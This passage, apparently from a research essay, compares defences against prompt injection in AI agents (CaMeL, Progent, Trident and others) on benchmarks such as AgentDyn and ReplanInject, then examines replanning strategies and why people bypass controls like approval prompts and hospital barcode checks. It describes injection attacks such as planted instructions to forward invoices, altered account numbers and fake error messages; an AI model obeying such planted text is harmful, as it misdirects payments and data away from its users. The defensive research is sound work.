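The count of 6 in 97 comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark with the opposite composition in February 2026. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, divided equally among online shopping, GitHub and everyday chores. An average task takes 7.1 steps, involves about three applications and comes with 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps, 1.4 applications and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

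Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way. For instance, a payment over $500 triggers an email with a one-time password that the agent must find and enter. An attempt to upload code fails because of a conflict, and the agent learns from the error message that it must download the latest version first. In a shopping task, a friend emails the user to ask them to buy her a light bulb.

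Some of these tasks could be planned in advance if the planner had complete documentation for its tools, as Piet and colleagues assume. The documentation for the bank's payment tool would include the $500 limit, so the planner could write a branch that fetches the password. It still couldn't write such a branch for the light bulb task. So AgentDyn's figure of 100% and WebArena's of 0% partly reflect opposite assumptions about what the planner knows.

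Li and colleagues tested four defences against prompt injection that restrict what an agent may do:

- **CaMeL** fixes the whole program in advance.
- **Tool Filter** has a model choose the necessary tools from the request and removes the rest.
- **DRIFT** plans first, but a second check can allow departures from the plan.
- **Progent** writes permissions for each tool and updates them as results arrive.

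The table gives success rates without any attack. The AgentDojo figures come from *Trident*, which tested only two of the four defences.

| | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | AgentDyn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3% | 71.7% | 86.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 28.3% | – |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 0% | – |
| Progent | 6.7% | 16.7% | 83.5% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 46.4% |

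Progent lowered Claude's success rate by 3 percentage points on AgentDojo and 55 on AgentDyn. CaMeL lowered it by 40 points on AgentDojo and 72 on AgentDyn, where agents using CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried. They report that Tool Filter also kept a high success rate on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it usually removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request and became essential later. For example, an agent without email tools can't fetch a one-time password.

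Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolution Under Fire* and found much the same pattern. With GPT-4o mini, the undefended agent completed 27 of the 60 tasks, DRIFT completed 9, Progent and Tool Filter completed 3 each, and CaMeL completed none. With a Qwen model, the undefended agent completed 41 and none of the four defences completed more than 4. DRIFT, which had done best in most of the original tests, completed none. This independent check is useful because several of AgentDyn's developers had also built DRIFT.

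Stronger models made the loss larger on AgentDyn. The undefended agent improved from 47% with GPT-4o mini to 72% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while CaMeL stayed at zero. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL tended to lose less with stronger models because they could write better programs. A better program doesn't help if the model doesn't yet know which action is necessary when it writes the program.

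However, not all of these losses come from committing to a plan. AgentDyn's tasks are longer than AgentDojo's and offer more tools, and Li and colleagues attribute Progent's poor results mainly to the difficulty of setting permissions for so many tools. CaMeL's security rules may also account for some of its failures on AgentDyn, since *Trident* found that the rules stopped 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs on ReplanInject, another benchmark of mostly data-dependent tasks. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn therefore doesn't show that a fixed program without those rules would fail every task.

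### How the mix of tasks changes the result

A benchmark's overall capability cost is an average over the tasks it happens to contain. If *d* is the share of data-dependent tasks, then

```
cost = (1 − d) × (loss on plannable tasks) + d × (loss on data-dependent tasks)
```

Suppose a reactive agent completes 80% of plannable tasks and 60% of data-dependent ones, while an agent with a fixed program completes 76% and 0%. The fixed program then loses 4 percentage points on plannable tasks and 60 on data-dependent ones. If a fraction *d* of all tasks are data-dependent, the overall loss is 4 + 56*d* points.

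| Data-dependent share | Reactive agent | Fixed program | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (WebArena, according to Piet and colleagues) | 80.0% | 76.0% | 4.0 points |
| 6% (AgentDojo, according to Li and colleagues) | 78.8% | 71.4% | 7.4 points |
| 20% | 76.0% | 60.8% | 15.2 points |
| 50% | 70.0% | 38.0% | 32.0 points |
| 100% (AgentDyn) | 60.0% | 0% | 60.0 points |

Both agents stay the same from row to row, but the measured capability loss rises from 4 points to 60. A developer who tested only on AgentDojo might consider the fixed program a reasonable compromise and not notice that it fails every data-dependent task.

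The mix of plannable and data-dependent tasks can even determine which agent scores higher. Baya's fixed programs beat the reactive agent by 11 points on WebArena. If they kept that lead on plannable tasks but trailed by 60 points on data-dependent ones, the two would tie when 11(1 − *d*) = 60*d*, which gives a data-dependent share *d* of about 15%. Above that share, the reactive agent would do better.

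The same problem arises within a single benchmark. By the broader definition in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Under the losses assumed above, an agent whose plans have no branches would lose about 7 points on the office tasks and about 28 on the banking tasks.

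The formula also limits how much of a measured loss can come from data-dependent tasks. If only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning, failing all of them lowers the success rate by at most 6 points. Under the broader definition, which yields 20 such tasks, the limit is 21 points. With Claude, CaMeL lost 40 points on AgentDojo, so even under the broader definition, about half of that loss must have come from something else, such as its security rules or mistakes in its programs.

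### How common are data-dependent tasks in real use?

Applying the formula to real work requires knowing what share of the tasks people give agents is data-dependent, which nobody seems to have measured directly. The nearest evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of people working on 86 deployed systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows, and 68% of the surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

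These figures suggest that plannable work was enough to make many agents useful in 2025. But they count systems rather than tasks, and the researchers warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The researchers also found that organisations deliberately gave up some capability to keep agents controllable and reliable. A company may choose a predefined workflow because its tasks suit one, or it may leave out the tasks that don't, which a survey of deployed systems can't count.

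Frequent human involvement can also hide data-dependent work. If the office manager reads the caterer's email and then tells the agent to pay €1,840 and confirm 34 guests, the agent receives a fully specified task. The job still depended on the email's contents, but the manager did the replanning instead of the agent.

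## How much of the loss can be recovered by allowing limited replanning?

An agent that follows a fixed plan leaves the caterer's question unanswered, but it doesn't need complete freedom to answer it. Designers have loosened commitment in three ways. They let the agent revise its plan every few steps, let it revise only when a check fails, or leave the steps open and set fixed limits on what it may do.

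### Replanning every few steps

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often a language model wrote a new plan. Their main test was Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters to unlock 22 achievements. Some agents planned before every action, some every few steps and some never. Between plans, the agent chose one action at a time, with its latest plan and recent observations in its prompt. The table gives scores for Llama 3.3 70B as a share of the maximum.

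| How often the agent planned | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and scored lower. The differences in score are small, since 0.036 of the maximum is less than one achievement. None of these agents was bound to a plan, since one never planned and the others could depart from their plans at any step. The experiment therefore tests how often an agent should rewrite an advisory plan, not how much it loses when it must follow one.

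A second test suggests why frequent planning can hurt. The agent had to find its way through a network of which it could see only the nearby part, and the researchers counted how often it went straight back to the place it had just left. The agent that planned at every step did this most, apparently because each new plan could reverse the last. Paglieri and colleagues express the cost of planning roughly as

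```
cost = tokens + delay + k × planning frequency × (1 − plan quality)
```

where *k* is a constant. The last term stands for instability, which they didn't measure directly. It implies that an agent with better plans can afford to write them more often.

The best planning frequency also depended on the model. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task when it never planned or planned about once, at the start.

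In other settings, replanning at every step works best. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested a controller that pushes a block into position. It succeeded in 33.7 of 64 tasks on average when it replanned at every step, 16.8 when it replanned every four steps and 12.9 when it replanned every six. Replanning every four steps instead of every six thus recovered less than a fifth of the gap between replanning every six steps and replanning at every step. A likely reason for the contrast with Crafter is that Llama still looked at the game before each action, whereas a controller partway through a plan can't correct its next push.

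### Training an agent to choose its moments

Telling a model to plan "only when necessary" didn't work reliably in Crafter, because models tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide when to plan. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which the 70B model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It then played the game itself and learned from its scores.

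The trained agent scored 0.387, slightly above the best result of the much larger model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. The same small model scored 0.298 when trained through both stages without plans. Models that skipped the imitation stage scored lower, at 0.210 with plans and 0.274 without them.

As training continued, the agent planned less often and wrote shorter plans. By another model's ratings, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced a further 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. It did neither with about two-fifths of its plans. The agent also played the same game it trained on, so it may not have learned when to replan in other settings.

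### What each replan costs

Crafter pauses while the agent thinks, but most real tasks don't. *VLCP* (2026) describes a robot whose model rewrites its control code every 50 steps. In a typical rewrite, the model reads 43,000 tokens and writes about 350, which takes 18.8 seconds. The ten rewrites in a task take about three minutes in total. Rewriting at each of the 500 steps would take more than two and a half hours.

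High success rates can hide such delays. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, tested agents in three simulators and found settings where they completed every task but missed the deadline on 85.5–100% of their replanning calls. The prompts included the history of the task, so they grew longer and slower to process. The researchers' controller, BRACE, normally lets an agent replan only when three conditions hold:

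```
replan if  something has triggered it (a failure, a hazard or a timer)
      and  at least δ steps have passed since the last replanning call
      and  at least ω steps have passed since the plan last changed
```

BRACE can relax its limits on replanning after repeated failures, and it also removes the less useful parts of each prompt. Together, the limits and the shorter prompts cut tokens per call by 62–92% and reduced missed deadlines to 4.7–50%. In a harder setting, agents with BRACE succeeded 80% of the time, while agents with a fixed plan and agents that replanned without BRACE failed. Shorter prompts may explain much of that gain, so the result doesn't show how much the limits on replanning achieved alone.

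An agent can also save computation by deliberating more only when it is unsure. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a model propose five candidates for each action on 165 WebArena tasks. If the candidates largely agreed, the agent took the most popular one. If they didn't, another call to the model chose among them.

| How the agent chose each action | Success | Tokens per task |
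|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 38.8% | 96,000 |
| Most popular of five | 42.4% | 460,000 |
| Extra call at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 |
| Extra call only when candidates disagreed | 47.9% | 405,000 |

The 47.9% comes from the best of several disagreement thresholds, and the average across all of them was 45.6%. When the agent made the extra call at every step, it succeeded on 35.0% of the tasks where that call overruled a strong majority at least once, and on 46.9% of the others. Task length may explain part of this gap, since the agent has more chances to overrule a majority in longer tasks, which may also be harder. But the gap is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which reconsidering a good decision does more harm than good.

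### Replanning when a check fails

An agent can also keep its plan until something goes wrong, which works well when failures are obvious. Otani and colleagues let their planner replan only when a tool returned no valid result, and it matched a step-by-step agent on about 3,000 questions that required looking up facts in databases or Wikipedia. They argue that fixed plans looked brittle in earlier studies partly because the agents had no way to recover from a failed step. Replanning on failure was enough for these questions, but we can't tell from their main comparison how much it added, because it doesn't include an agent that never replans.

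Failures on websites are harder to detect. A click on the wrong link usually opens a perfectly normal page, so the software needs some way of judging whether the step has worked. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, used a language model for this on 104 tasks from live websites. Their agent works as follows:

1. A planner writes a list of subgoals.
2. An executor carries out each subgoal by clicking, typing or searching.
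3. The model looks at the current page and the actions so far, and answers yes or no to whether the subgoal has had its intended effect.
4. If the subgoal still isn't complete after several attempts, the model decides whether the plan is worth saving. It then writes either the remaining steps or a completely new plan.

In one task, the agent had to find the deals at a particular theme park. It tried three times to select the park from a menu and failed each time. The website was working normally, and the checker correctly reported that the agent had never selected the park.

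When the researchers checked 50 of these verdicts by hand, they agreed with 41, or 82%. If each verdict has an independent 18% chance of being wrong, an agent with four subgoals gets four correct verdicts only 45% of the time. A wrong verdict can make the agent abandon a plan that is working or continue with one that has failed.

Aghzal and colleagues allowed one round of replanning. They report that it substantially raised the shares of subgoals and tasks completed with GPT-5 nano, but that Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. They also compared the original and revised plans with plans written by people, and the revised plans were less similar. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 61% to 56%. For plans in a formal planning language, it fell from 68% to 59%, and the share of human steps missing altogether rose from 2% to 15%. Aghzal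 and colleagues didn't count how many revised plans were better than the originals.

These figures may make the revised plans look worse than they were. The model was told to leave out completed steps when it continued an old plan, so the agent may have already carried out some of the missing steps. The revised plans were also easier to execute, probably because the planner had by then learned something about the website.

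Some of the gain may also have come just from getting another try at the task. Better plans could help only to a limited extent, because GPT-5 nano completed 36% of tasks even when people wrote its plans. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page.

Checking also can't reverse an irreversible mistake, as FF-Replan showed when it ran into dead ends.

### Fixing limits and leaving the steps open

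The third approach drops the list of steps. A builder fixes which actions the agent may take, with which recipients and amounts, and lets it choose among them as it learns more. *Trident* describes a system of this kind, which divides the work among three language models:

- The planner chooses actions but never reads text from outsiders.
- The data model reads that text but can't use tools.
- The policy model writes the limits for each task and sees neither the outside text nor what the planner proposes.

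Ordinary software, called the monitor, checks everything these models produce. The paper uses a caterer's email as its own example, so its rules fit the office manager's request with few changes:

1. Before anyone uses the agent, an administrator writes limits that apply to every task. For instance, the agent may pay at most €5,000 at a time, only to suppliers on file, and may email only colleagues and those suppliers.
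2. The policy model reads the manager's request and writes narrower limits, such as one payment and one supplier to correspond with. It doesn't know who will need paying, so it leaves a blank for the account number. Only the company's supplier records can fill that blank.
3. The planner opens the caterer's email but receives only a label for it. The text stays sealed.
4. The planner asks the data model questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Is there an invoice? Which of the three suppliers on file sent it? Does she ask how many guests are coming? The planner can also ask for the amount due, but that comes back sealed.
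5. The planner looks up the caterer's record, and the monitor copies her account number from there into the payment rule.
6. The planner proposes paying the sealed amount to that account. The monitor checks that it is no more than €5,000 and makes the payment, which uses up the one payment allowed.
7. The planner finds the guest count in the office calendar, which outsiders can't edit, and replies to the caterer.

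The planner didn't have to plan the calendar lookup before the agent opened the email. If the caterer asks about allergies instead, the planner can ask which of several subjects she mentions, then look up the answer.

The limits also stop some attacks that succeed against a fixed plan. If someone has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent still pays the account in the supplier record. If someone has planted an instruction to forward other suppliers' invoices to an unfamiliar address, the monitor stops the agent from following it. A second payment to the caterer, perhaps for a broken dish, is within the administrator's limits but exceeds the limit for this task, so the monitor sends it to the manager for approval.

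The limits don't guarantee that the agent does the right thing within them. For example, someone who changes the amount from €1,840 to €4,900 will get the larger sum.

### What a budget of bits permits

Each answer the planner receives lets whoever wrote the email influence what the agent does next. Trident measures this influence in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and an answer from a list of *n* options uses log₂ *n* bits. The three questions above use 1 + log₂ 3 + 1 ≈ 3.58 bits, which corresponds to 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible combinations of answers.

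Suppose the administrator sets a budget of three bits. The planner could ask three yes-or-no questions: whether there is an invoice, whether the caterer wants a guest count, and whether she wants to change the date. There are 2³ = 8 combinations of answers, so the text of the email can lead the agent to at most eight different courses of action. With a budget of zero, the agent follows the same course whatever the email says.

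A branching plan with three yes-or-no tests also has up to eight paths, but its planner must write them all in advance, whereas Trident's planner can choose its second question after getting the answer to the first.

Sometimes the planner also learns from whether an action succeeded. Trident deducts one bit from a separate feedback budget each time the action's success or failure might depend on sealed text. With an influence budget of β bits and a feedback budget of σ bits, the researchers proved that outsiders can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. The proof treats the user's request, the user's approval decisions and any random choices by the models as fixed.

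This guarantee weakens on realistic tasks. In a published example, the agent compares two suppliers' offers and pays the cheapest supplier that can meet a deadline. This task uses 14.8 bits, which allow about 28,000 courses of action. Typical runs on the researchers' benchmark used 19–26 bits of influence and 5–10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even the lowest of these figures add up to 24 bits, which allow nearly 17 million courses of action.

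The researchers set the budgets high enough that they never stopped a run, so Trident's measured security came from the sealed text, the limits and the approval requests. They estimated that capping each budget at 32 bits would have lowered the completion rate under attack from 54% to 49% with GPT-4.1 and by 8–15 points with the other models. A small budget doesn't ensure safety, because even one yes-or-no answer can cause harm if the limits permit a harmful action.

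### How much success Trident recovers

ReplanInject is designed to test tasks whose plans depend on what the agent reads. It has 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 22 of them, the request names the action, but a document determines a condition or choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed. In another 18, a document determines which actions are needed. Three requests amount to "do what this email says", and the other two fully specify the task and serve as controls.

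Each task has two possible attacks, and each attack is written in four styles. One style imitates an error message and presents the attack as the way to fix the error. The table shows how often agents completed the user's task when the material contained an attack.

| | ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 | ReplanInject, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
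| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 56.9% | 86.8% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% | 26.8% | 39.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 46.0% | 83.9% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 55.7% | 64.0% | 85.1% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 82.4% |

FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, hides untrusted values from the planner. Its version with approvals can reveal them and then ask the user to approve actions that break its rules. Trident completed 55% of ReplanInject tasks with the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 34% for Progent, and 74% with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 69% for Progent.

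Runs without attacks give a better measure of lost capability. On ReplanInject with GPT-4.1, the undefended agent completed about 86% of tasks, CaMeL 7% and Trident 61%. Trident therefore recovered about two-thirds of the success that CaMeL lost. On AgentDojo, it recovered 64% of the loss with GPT-4.1 and 82% with Claude.

These shares overstate how much success an agent can recover just by choosing its own steps, because CaMeL's security rules caused many of its failures. The researchers also granted every approval request that Trident made. If they had allowed only one request per task, Trident would have completed 48–59% of the attacked ReplanInject tasks instead of 54–74%. Approving requests also takes up someone's time.

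Trident recovered least on the tasks that are hardest to plan. On the 18 tasks where a document determines which actions are necessary, it completed 22–41% of attacked runs, depending on the model. The researchers read 48 failed runs and found one in which the planner needed text that Trident had sealed. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. In another 18, the data model answered a question incorrectly or the planner stopped too soon. Better models might therefore recover more even if the limits stayed the same.

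With Claude, FIDES with approvals beat Trident by 11 points, and its lead came from these same 18 tasks. In 90% of its runs, the FIDES planner read text derived from untrusted material, and after that the user's judgement was the only protection.

With GPT-4.1 and every approval request granted, attacks on ReplanInject succeeded in 68% of runs without a defence, 33% with Progent, 6.5% with FIDES and 4.1% with Trident. Progent did badly because it updates its permissions after reading tool results, so planted text can widen them. Every attack on Trident would have failed if the user had rejected all requests that showed the attacker's action, but real users will sometimes approve one by mistake.

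Trident cost $0.10–0.24 per ReplanInject run, compared with at most $0.05 for an undefended agent. The researchers avoided the newest models, which resist most of the attacks in these benchmarks.

### The caterer's email under each approach

Suppose the manager approves the original four-step plan and the agent may revise it after every second step. The agent finds the email, reads the invoice and can then add a calendar lookup before paying and replying. If it could revise the plan only after the fourth step, it would have to send a second email about the guests, and it would already have paid even if the caterer had asked to postpone the payment.

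An agent that replans on failure might answer the caterer's question or ignore it, depending on what it checks. It would miss her question about the guests if it checked only whether the payment went through. Checking whether it had dealt with everything she asked for would catch the question, but planted text can make that check fail too. An attacker could also fake a failure by adding a line such as "That account is closed, please use this one". Baya avoids this by returning only restricted error messages to its planner, but this leaves the caterer's question unanswered.

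| | Revise every two steps | Revise when a check fails | Fix limits (Trident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The next two steps | The whole plan until a check fails | Permitted recipients, maximum amount, number of payments |
| What can change | Everything after those steps | Everything after the failure | The choice and order of permitted actions |
| Her question about guests | Answered | Answered only if a check covers it | Answered if the planner asks about it |
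| Planted request to forward invoices | May enter the next revision | May enter if planted text causes a failure | Refused |
| Altered account number | Paid | Paid | Not paid |

Reg
ularly revising the plan loses most of the benefit of reviewing it in advance. The manager can rely on only the next two steps, and must either approve each revision or accept that the original plan was a draft. The number of times the planner runs can still be limited, which roughly limits its cost.

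Replanning on failure keeps more of the benefit of the manager's approval, because the agent carries out exactly the plan the manager approved if every check passes. After a failure, the approval no longer covers the remaining steps, but if the agent repairs the old plan, the manager may have only a few changes to review.

With fixed limits, the manager never sees a list of steps, so she can't notice, for example, that the agent will pay the invoice without comparing it with the quote. An auditor can later confirm that every payment was permitted, but not that the manager intended it. But the manager knows before the agent opens the email that the agent can't pay anyone outside the supplier records without breaking the administrator's rules. A fixed plan could include the same payment rule, which would protect the four-step list from the altered account number too, but the caterer still wouldn't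 get her guest count.

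## When do rigid plans lead people to bypass controls?

Suppose the bank rejects the caterer's account number halfway through the plan that the office manager approved. An agent bound to that plan has to stop until the manager approves a change or starts over with a new request, which probably interrupts her other work. If this happens often, she may come to prefer an agent that doesn't stop, even though outsiders can redirect it more easily.

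Some surprises don't interrupt anyone at first. If the agent leaves the caterer's question about guests unanswered, the manager learns of it when the caterer writes again, so she still loses time, but later.

How often a plan stops depends partly on its length. Suppose each of its *n* steps has a probability *d* of needing something the plan doesn't allow. If the manager can approve a change and let the agent carry on, she should expect *nd* interruptions per task. If she must start over each time, and every attempt is equally likely to go wrong, she should expect 1/(1 − *d*)ⁿ − 1 restarts. The table uses a *d* of 2%.

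| Steps in the plan | Chance of no interruption | Interruptions, if she can approve changes | Restarts, if she can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 | 6.5 |
| 318 (the average task in OSWorld 2.0) | 0.2% | 6.4 | 616 |

Nobody would restart a task 616 times. The manager would use what she learned from each failed attempt to improve the next plan, so later attempts would be more likely to succeed. But she would also have to check what the agent had already done, so that it didn't pay the caterer twice.

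A fixed plan still interrupts her less often than an agent that asks permission for individual actions, but it can take more of her time. If half of the 20 steps need permission, she answers ten prompts per task. With a fixed plan, she approves the plan once and is interrupted an average of 0.4 times. If she answers a prompt in five seconds but needs five minutes to work out why a plan has stopped, the prompts take 50 seconds per task and the stopped plans take an average of two minutes.

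### A limited budget for compliance

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) studied how employees respond to this kind of burden in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewing 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves and, as they saw them, for the company. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which their compliance declines. They called this limited willingness a compliance budget and argued that companies should manage it as carefully as money.

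Separate controls all use up the same limited patience. According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden accumulates across tasks such as entering passwords, encrypting files and installing software updates, and the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one. A manager who has used up her patience on passwords might therefore give up on an agent's plan after only a few interruptions, especially during urgent work.

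People who bypass a control may still care about security. UCL's *Human-centred security policy* describes interviews with about 100 employees in each of two large organisations. When official security arrangements didn't fit their work, employees devised their own ways of balancing security and productivity, which the researchers called "shadow security". *Comply or die is dead*, which analysed interviews with 126 employees, also reports that one reason people didn't comply was that they thought security conflicted with productive work.

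One possible response is to loosen the control. UCL researchers analysed login records in 2003 and recommended allowing ten password attempts instead of the usual three, because lockouts were taking people away from their work. The British government's 2015 password guidance drew on this research.

These interviews explain why people bypass controls, but not how many interruptions it takes before they do. The best evidence on how often people bypass controls comes from hospitals.

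### Workarounds on hospital wards

A barcode system for giving medicines works much like an enforced plan. The doctor's order fixes the patient, drug, dose, route and time in advance. Before giving the drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the software raises an alert if either doesn't match the order.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses work, interviewed staff, attended meetings, drew on a formal analysis of what could go wrong, and examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround, in which staff skipped steps, did them out of order or did them in ways that policy didn't allow. None of the workarounds was malicious, and the 31 probable causes included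 flat batteries, missing wristbands, lost wireless connections and emergencies.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they recorded and for 4.2% of the patients. They usually did so because a check hadn't worked, not because they disagreed with its result. Of the 31,772 medication overrides with a usable explanation, 24,620 involved scanning failures that the nurse didn't explain further, and 5,062 involved damaged or missing barcodes.

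A smaller group of overrides resembles what happens when a fixed plan doesn't fit an unforeseen situation. For example, a patient needs 40 mg of a drug and the pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets, but the scanner accepts only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet, so the nurse overrides it even though the drug and dose are correct. Koppel and colleagues counted 1,098 overrides for partial doses, unexpected strengths and different formulations, about 3% of the total. A 2025 review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, also lists limited flexibility among the problems with these systems. But unreliable scanning led to far more of the recorded overrides than rigidity did.

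Override records also miss workarounds that never trigger an alert. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) instead observed nurses directly in Dutch hospitals for *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. They found workarounds in 66% of 5,793 administrations to 1,230 patients, and the most common was not scanning at all.

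The odds of a medication error were about three times as high when there was a workaround. If nurses made errors in 10% of administrations without workarounds, for instance, they would make errors in about 25% of those with them. The study doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors, since a rushed nurse may be more likely both to skip a scan and to make a mistake. Working conditions do seem to affect how often workarounds happen. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which also covers 5,793 administrations to 1,230 patients, found that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the morning.

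### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors who prescribe by computer see alerts about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Doctors most often justified an override by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

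Expert reviewers judged many of these overrides appropriate, with the share ranging from 29% to 100% across studies. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended something different in only 3.2% of cases. Half of all the alerts concerned the same combination of two types of blood thinner. A high override rate can therefore result from poor alerts rather than careless doctors.

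But frequent false alarms can also make people miss important alerts. Researchers define alert fatigue as a decline in doctors' response to a type of alert as they see more of it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* notes that fatigue from one type may spread to others. It also reports that the override rate for allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

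Doctors may pay more attention when there are fewer unimportant alerts. In primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant alerts, doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*). At a Saudi hospital, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 such alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The practices and the hospital differed in other ways, so screening may explain only part of the gap. Even with screened alerts, reviewers judged about a third of a sample of overrides inappropriate, though the sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often.

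### Approval prompts in a coding agent

The most detailed figures on agent users come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For a long time, it asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

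Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users.

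Many users avoid the prompts altogether. In the same report, Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and that 62% of users have used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A likely reason, given in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is that people can't start a long task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for permission. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted automatic checks because its engineers were tired of permission requests and were moving towards skipping checks entirely.

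Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is that users come to trust the agent and adjust the settings to suit themselves. Fatigue could produce the same trend, but experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them had replaced advance approval with watching the agent work.

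These rates are all for one company's product, and people may behave differently with agents that handle email or payments. Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI's Codex doesn't help here because it measured how often attacks succeeded, not how often Codex users approved requests.

### What people do with a fixed plan

A fixed plan stops only when something unusual happens, while permission prompts appear regardless, so people may take a stopped plan more seriously. They would also see far fewer stopped plans than prompts. If each step had a 2% chance of a problem, a user would have to delegate about 125 tasks of 20 steps to see 50 interruptions, while Anthropic's testers could see 50 prompts in one session. But a stopped plan takes more effort to deal with than a prompt, so people may lose patience after fewer interruptions.

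Claude Code's users seem to examine plans more closely than individual requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is encouraging for advance review, but it concerns only plans that haven't started. It is reasonable to infer from other controls that rigid plans lead people to bypass them, but neither Anthropic's figures nor the hospital studies measure how often people switch off an enforced plan because the AI agent keeps stopping.

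*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people work with an agent whose plan they can't change once execution starts. The 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated errands. In three of them, the agent's initial plan was flawed. One group could edit the plan beforehand, another could correct or replace each action during execution, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often each group got the right result.

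| Errand | Initial plan | Neither | Edit the plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
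| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

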